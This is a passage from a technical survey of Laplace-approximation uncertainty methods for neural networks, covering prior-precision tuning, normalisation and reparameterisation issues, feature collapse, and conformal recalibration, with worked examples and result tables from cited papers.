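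Choosing $\lambda$ on validation data avoids the worst values, but $\lambda$ matters most for inputs unlike the validation data. Suppose a two-class network gives two inputs the same logit of 4 and feature vectors of squared length 10. The training data contribute a curvature of 100 in the feature direction of one input and none in that of the other. The probit formula then gives these confidences:

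| $\lambda$ | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.981 | 0.967 |
| 1 | 0.981 | 0.858 |
| 0.1 | 0.981 | 0.653 |

A validation set of familiar inputs would barely distinguish the four values of $\lambda$. But if the network fits its training set almost perfectly, the curvature is small everywhere, so $\lambda$ also changes the confidence on familiar inputs and the validation data favour one value. A low validation ECE then shows that the variance is about right on average where the validation data lie, but it is no evidence about the variance elsewhere.

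The marginal likelihood uses a different criterion. Setting its derivative to zero, with the weights fixed, gives

$$\lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{g_i+\lambda},$$

where the $g_i$ are the eigenvalues of the data's curvature. The sum roughly counts the directions in weight space that the data determine, so $\lambda$ is about that count divided by the squared length of the weight vector. Held-out errors do not enter the condition, so the rule cannot compensate for missing variance as validation tuning apparently did on Llama 2.

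Tuning on out-of-distribution data has the opposite weakness, because a value that suits unfamiliar inputs may be wrong for ordinary ones. In *Addressing the Inconsistency in Bayesian Deep Learning via Generalized Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) found such a conflict with a related setting, a number $T$ that multiplies the data's curvature $M$ and makes the covariance $(TM+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The variance in a direction with curvature $m$ is $1/(Tm+\lambda)$, so $T$ mainly changes the variance in directions that the data determine, and $\lambda$ mainly changes it in the others. With a LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images rose with $T$ and then levelled off, while a small $T$ gave the high entropy they wanted on Japanese characters and house numbers.

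The experiment does not show that a well-chosen $T$ improves calibration. Chen and colleagues predicted by sampling weights and running the original network, a method Immer and colleagues had found to ruin accuracy. A large $T$ shrinks the Gaussian towards the trained weights, so accuracy should recover even if the uncertainty estimates are poor. Chen and colleagues also counted low entropy on ordinary images as a success, although an overconfident network would have low entropy too.

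The best $T$ also depended on the curvature approximation. KFAC levelled off earlier than the diagonal and a corrected version of KFAC, and its matrix for the LeNet's last layer had a norm of about $10^9$, far above the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the form of the approximation, but a scaling error is also possible. Summing both factors over MNIST's 60,000 training images, instead of averaging one of them, would make the product 60,000 times too large.

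### Training that stops short of a minimum

The Laplace approximation assumes that the trained weights minimise the loss. If they do not, their norm should not be used in the condition for $\lambda$. On a one-dimensional problem with a network of 2,600 weights, Antorán and colleagues found that the usual marginal likelihood gave error bars wider than the spread of all the targets. Weber and colleagues note that the linearised posterior has a valid covariance at any setting of the weights, so the user gets no warning of the failure.

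The remedy uses the loss of the linearised network, which is convex and so has a well-defined minimum:

1. Linearise the network at the trained weights and compute the curvature there, as usual.
2. Minimise the linearised network's regularised loss for the current $\lambda$.
3. Update $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood, using the length of the new weight vector.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\lambda$ settles, and use it in the variance formula.

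The trained network still supplies the mean prediction. The table gives the test NLL when $\lambda$ is chosen with the trained weights or with the linearised optimum, and with a single $\lambda$ for the whole network or one per layer. FixUp is a method for training residual networks without normalisation layers. The U-Net reconstructs images of characters from noisy measurements.

| Network | Trained weights, one $\lambda$ | Trained weights, $\lambda$ per layer | Linearised optimum, one $\lambda$ | Linearised optimum, $\lambda$ per layer |
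|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, digits as point clouds | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Small ResNet, MNIST | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net, reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50 with FixUp, CIFAR-10 | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

The correction helps in every row except where a separate $\lambda$ per layer had already fixed the problem in the transformer. Training for longer does not remove the need for it. Antorán and colleagues expected the two choices of $\lambda$ to give more similar predictions as training continued, but the predictions moved further apart.

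These comparisons show that the usual procedure can do great damage, but they do not include the plain network, so they do not show that the corrected posterior beats it. The theory also does not explain all of the gain. A simplified form of the linearised model, exact only for fully normalised networks, lowered the NLL further, to 0.112 for the ResNet-50 and 0.128 for the version with FixUp, even though its derivation does not hold for the FixUp version.

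A last-layer posterior has the same failure, but correcting it takes little computation because, with the features fixed, step 2 is ordinary linear or logistic regression on stored feature vectors. Adapters trained without weight decay, as in Laplace-LoRA, are an extreme case because their weights were not trained to minimise a regularised loss. This may partly explain why the marginal likelihood worked so badly for the output-layer posterior on Llama 2.

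### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation divides activations by their standard deviation, so multiplying the weights that feed into it by any $k>0$ leaves the network's output unchanged. The weight-decay penalty, however, keeps falling as $k$ shrinks. Antorán and colleagues conclude that the regularised loss of such a network has no minimum. The scale the weights reach in training depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the weight decay.

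The scale $k$ of the normalised weights should not affect the uncertainty, but with a single fixed $\lambda$ it does. Doubling these weights halves the gradients with respect to them, so they contribute a quarter as much predictive variance before any data arrive. If all the uncertain weights were normalised together, maximising the marginal likelihood would compensate by dividing $\lambda$ by four, but it cannot do so when normalised and unnormalised weights share one $\lambda$. Antorán and colleagues prove that a separate $\lambda$ for each normalised group makes the predictions independent of $k$, provided one also uses the linearised optimum.

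The gains from this second correction are large for the U-Net and small for most of the classifiers. A separate $\lambda$ for each layer made a small FixUp ResNet slightly worse, but that network has no normalised weights, so the theory does not predict an improvement there.

When a layer is followed by normalisation, the scale of its weights is arbitrary. A last-layer posterior largely avoids this problem because the output layer usually has no normalisation after it. Subnetwork posteriors are more exposed because the scale can affect which weights the method selects. For example, multiplying a normalised layer's weights by 10 divides its mean squared gradients by 100, so Gradient-Laplace might drop the whole layer from the subset even though the network still computes the same function.

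### The same function with different weights

Rescaling is possible without normalisation layers too. In the two-weight network $f(x) = w\max(0,ux)$, the settings $u=1$, $w=3$ and $u=10$, $w=0.3$ give the same function. The Gaussians around them differ because the curvature differs.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the underfitting of sampled Laplace to directions in weight space that leave every training prediction unchanged to first order. Such directions exist whenever a network has more weights than training outputs. The data contribute no curvature along them, so the Gaussian keeps the full prior variance there.

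Moving the weights in directions that the training data leave undetermined doesn't change the linearised network's predictions on the training inputs. In the original network, the weight settings that give the same function lie on a curved surface, so a long straight step leaves that surface and changes the function. At $u=1$, $w=3$, one such direction increases $u$ by $t$ and decreases $w$ by $3t$. For $x>0$, the linearised output stays at $3x$, but the original network's output is $3(1-t^2)x$, which is zero at $t=1$ and $-9x$ at $t=2$. Roy and colleagues support this account by showing that sampled Laplace underfits less when they add training data to a network of fixed size, which leaves fewer undetermined directions.

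Their remedy, Laplace diffusion, replaces the single jump with a random walk. It takes a small random step in the directions that change the training predictions, recomputes the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ at the new weights, and repeats:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sqrt{2h}\,G(\theta_t)^{-1/2}\varepsilon_t,$$

where $h$ is the step size, $\varepsilon_t$ is standard Gaussian noise, and the inverse square root covers only the non-zero eigenvalues of $G$. They tested it with the original network's predictions, on a LeNet with 44,000 weights and a ResNet with 270,000, and used the same $\lambda$ for every method. The table gives the test NLL.

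| Trained on | Plain network | Last layer | All weights, linearised | All weights, sampled | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.306 | 3.812 | 0.042 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.279 | 0.280 | 0.423 | 4.507 | 0.275 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.614 | 0.997 | 0.403 |

The diffusion repairs most of the damage, which supports the diagnosis. It is less convincing as a practical remedy, because it matches or slightly outperforms the plain network on the two small datasets but does worse on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from the paper's appendix; the main text gives 0.345. The method also needs the Gauss-Newton matrix at many points, and Roy and colleagues say that diagonal and block-diagonal approximations break the invariance it relies on.

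The ECE values in the same paper cannot be standard ECE. On MNIST, the plain network has 98.8% accuracy and 99.2% mean confidence, so its standard ECE can be at most 0.020, the sum of the two shortfalls from 100%. The paper reports 0.198.

The table also shows that restricting the posterior to the last layer avoids a failure. The last-layer posterior stays close to the plain network because the network is linear in its last-layer weights, so changing them has the effect the linearisation predicts. But it also stays close partly because it adds very little variance at this $\lambda$, so it cannot correct overconfidence either.

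Last-layer posteriors still depend on how the weights are scaled. With one training example at $x=1$ and $\lambda=\tau^2=1$, the last-layer variance at $x=1$ is 0.5 for $u=1$, 0.99 for $u=10$ and 0.01 for $u=0.1$, although all three networks compute the same function. Choosing $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood undoes a rescaling that affects all the features equally, but not different rescalings of different features, since the layer has only one $\lambda$. At an exact minimum, weight decay would fix each scale by making $u$ and $w$ equal in size, but training seldom reaches one.

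### Logits that all rise together

When a network has many outputs, the computation and storage needed for Jacobians make it hard to obtain a posterior over all the weights. In the Gaussian-process form, the matrix for ImageNet has 1.2 billion rows, one for each pair of image and class. Antorán Cabiscol handled this case by drawing posterior samples with stochastic gradient descent. To his knowledge, this was the first Bayesian inference at that scale that did not assume some independence between weights.

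The last layer avoids most of the cost, but the multiclass probit formula, which ignores covariances between logits, can still distort its predictions. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The training data therefore never constrain such a shift, and the matrix $\Lambda_n = \mathrm{diag}(p_n)-p_np_n^\top$ contributes no curvature to it. In a last-layer posterior with a full covariance, the shift keeps its prior variance however many examples there are, and adds

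$$\frac{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}{\lambda C}$$

to the variance of each of the $C$ logits.

With ten classes, $\lambda=1$, a feature vector of squared length 100, one logit of 4 and nine of 0, the plain network's confidence is 0.86. The shift shared by all logits adds a variance of 10 to each. If the posterior has no other variance, averaging the softmax over it still gives exactly 0.86, because the shift doesn't change the softmax, but the probit formula gives 0.40. Tuning on validation data will raise $\lambda$ to correct this underconfidence, but a larger $\lambda$ also removes useful variance on unfamiliar inputs.

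Subtracting the shared term from every variance before applying the formula removes this part of the error, but not the part due to correlations between particular classes. Sampling logits from the full Gaussian, as in Laplace-LoRA, accounts for both. At the same feature length and $\lambda$, the shared term is a hundred times smaller with 1,000 classes than with ten. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, list another alternative, approximating the distribution of the softmax probabilities by a Dirichlet, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one.

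### Features that hide the difference

If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, a last-layer posterior gives both inputs the same variance, whatever its $\lambda$ or covariance. This failure, known as feature collapse, comes from restricting the posterior to the last layer.

Let $f(x_1,x_2) = w\max(0,u_1x_1+u_2x_2)$ with $w=3$, $u_1=1$ and $u_2=0$, and suppose that $x_2$ was zero in all the training data. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,100)$ both have a feature value of 1, so a last-layer posterior gives them the same predictive variance. A posterior over all the weights includes $u_2$, which the training data do not constrain. With prior precision $\lambda=1$, that weight alone adds a variance of $(3\times100)^2 = 90{,}000$ at $(1,100)$.

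Distance-aware methods change the training so that the features keep inputs apart. The spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can stretch its input and then puts a Gaussian process on the features. In a residual block, which computes $x+g(x)$, the limit also prevents collapse. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ times the distance between two inputs, with $c<1$, then

$$\lVert (x+g(x)) - (x'+g(x'))\rVert \ge (1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

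Other methods of this kind measure the distance from an input's features to the centre of each class, or the density of the training features around it. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these methods as top-tier at detecting OOD inputs. The methods need only one forward pass, but those that constrain the features cannot be applied to a network already trained without the constraint.

It is less clear how often collapse explains poor detection. Wilson and colleagues trained a small network on three clusters of points in the plane, and the variance of both the last-layer and the full posterior grew with distance from the clusters. This is an easy test, because a plane has few directions for a network to ignore. On images, Roy and colleagues' last-layer posterior had a higher AUROC than linearised Laplace over all the weights for all eight pairs of training set and OOD set. With Fashion-MNIST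 as the training set and digits as the OOD set, for instance, it scored 0.761 against 0.625. But the last-layer posterior's AUROC was always within 0.010 of the plain network's, so the detection came from the trained network and not from the posterior's variance.

The wine experiment of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues points to another cause. Rich-BLL separated white wines from red better than the plain last layer did. Both variances are functions of the last-layer features, so the features must have contained the difference between the wines, and the plain posterior gave too little weight to the feature directions that showed it. A better prior on the last layer can correct that error. If the features no longer contain the difference, only changing the earlier layers or including uncertainty in them can help.

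### Other ways to use one solution

Separately trained networks helped on the image benchmarks and also in a recent robotics experiment with a much larger model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests SmolVLA, a robot controller with 550 million weights. The paper scores uncertainty by comparing SmolVLA with a second model, and measures how closely high scores go with low task success. A separately trained second model did much better than one drawn from a diagonal last-layer posterior. Fitting that posterior took about five hours per checkpoint on one graphics card, longer than training the ensemble of separate models.

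The scores are correlations, so a variance that is too small by a constant factor cannot explain the gap. A model drawn from the last-layer posterior has the same features as the original and can differ only in its last-layer weights. But the experiment changed several things at once, so the diagonal approximation may also have contributed.

Rodemann and colleagues keep a single solution but approximate the prediction directly. Their self-supervised Laplace approximation adds the model's own prediction $\hat y$ for a new input $x$ to the training data, refits the model, and measures how much the fit changes. With $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta_+$ for the weights before and after the refit, $\ell$ and $\ell_+$ for the log-likelihoods, $\pi$ for the prior density, and $F$ and $F_+$ for the curvature matrices of the likelihood, the approximation is

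$$\log p(\hat y\mid x) \approx \bigl[\ell_+(\hat\theta_+)-\ell(\hat\theta)\bigr] + \log\frac{\pi(\hat\theta_+)}{\pi(\hat\theta)} - \frac12\log\frac{\det F_+}{\det F}.$$

A low value means high uncertainty. Refitting for every test input would be very slow, so the paper also gives a version that avoids it. The paper reports better calibration than the classical Laplace approximation on simulated and real regression tasks.

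The method adds little to a last-layer posterior. In linear regression, fitting the model's own prediction does not move the weights, so the prior term vanishes. The likelihood term is $-\frac12\log(2\pi\tau^2)$ and the curvature term is $-\frac12\log(1+s^2/\tau^2)$, where $s^2$ is the ordinary last-layer variance with a flat prior. Their sum is the log of the peak density of a Gaussian with variance $\tau^2+s^2$, which is the variance the standard formula gives. Any improvement must therefore come from weights in which the network is not linear.

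### Recalibrating the intervals

Conformal prediction corrects the width of the predictive intervals without changing the posterior. It divides the absolute error on each held-out calibration example by the predicted standard deviation, takes roughly the 90th percentile of these ratios, and multiplies every new standard deviation by it. If the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the resulting intervals contain at least 90% of new targets on average, even if the predicted variances are inaccurate. If a restriction makes every variance too small by the same factor, the percentile grows and the intervals do not change.

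Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, apply this to a last-layer posterior. Their network predicts a noise variance $h^2(x)$ for each input as well as a mean, and the variance used for the intervals is

$$v(x) = h^2(x) + \phi(x)^\top\Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_{n}\frac{\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top}{h^2(x_n)}\Bigr)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

Noisy training examples therefore count for less in the posterior. The value of $\lambda$ is chosen on a held-out part of the training set, so that the calibration data are not used to tune it.

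On eight regression datasets, CLAPS covered 89.8% of the targets, while intervals that used the same network and only the learned noise $h^2(x)$ covered 90.0%. The last-layer term made the intervals 1.3% narrower on average and improved the interval score (width plus a penalty for missed targets) by 1.1%. The gain was 1.8% for the fifth of test inputs furthest from the training data in feature space. Intervals of constant width scored 25.5% worse than those based on $h^2(x)$, so most of the improvement over constant width came from the learned noise.

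In simulations with thinly sampled regions, the last-layer term did not work quite as intended, because it made intervals in the sparse region slightly narrower relative to those in the dense region. The ratio of sparse to dense interval widths was 4.40, against 4.44 for the noise alone. In a further simulation, an unweighted version of the posterior had a better overall interval score than CLAPS (3.60 against 3.64), so there is little evidence that weighting by noise is a general improvement.

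In *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025), Laplace intervals already contained too few of the targets, and restricting the posterior to the last layer made this much worse. Split conformal prediction with a last-layer scale restored coverage, but its intervals were no tighter than those without per-input scaling.

The same paper also uses the Gauss-Newton matrix to approximate full conformal prediction, which would otherwise require retraining for every candidate target. The last-layer version's intervals covered far too few targets on three datasets. A variant that splits the data and then refines the intervals restored coverage, and its intervals were competitive in width with those of the version that uses all the weights.

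Conformal guarantees hold on average over inputs like the calibration data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly shifted input may map to familiar features and receive a small last-layer term. Its interval can then be too narrow, and this won't be visible in the calibration set.
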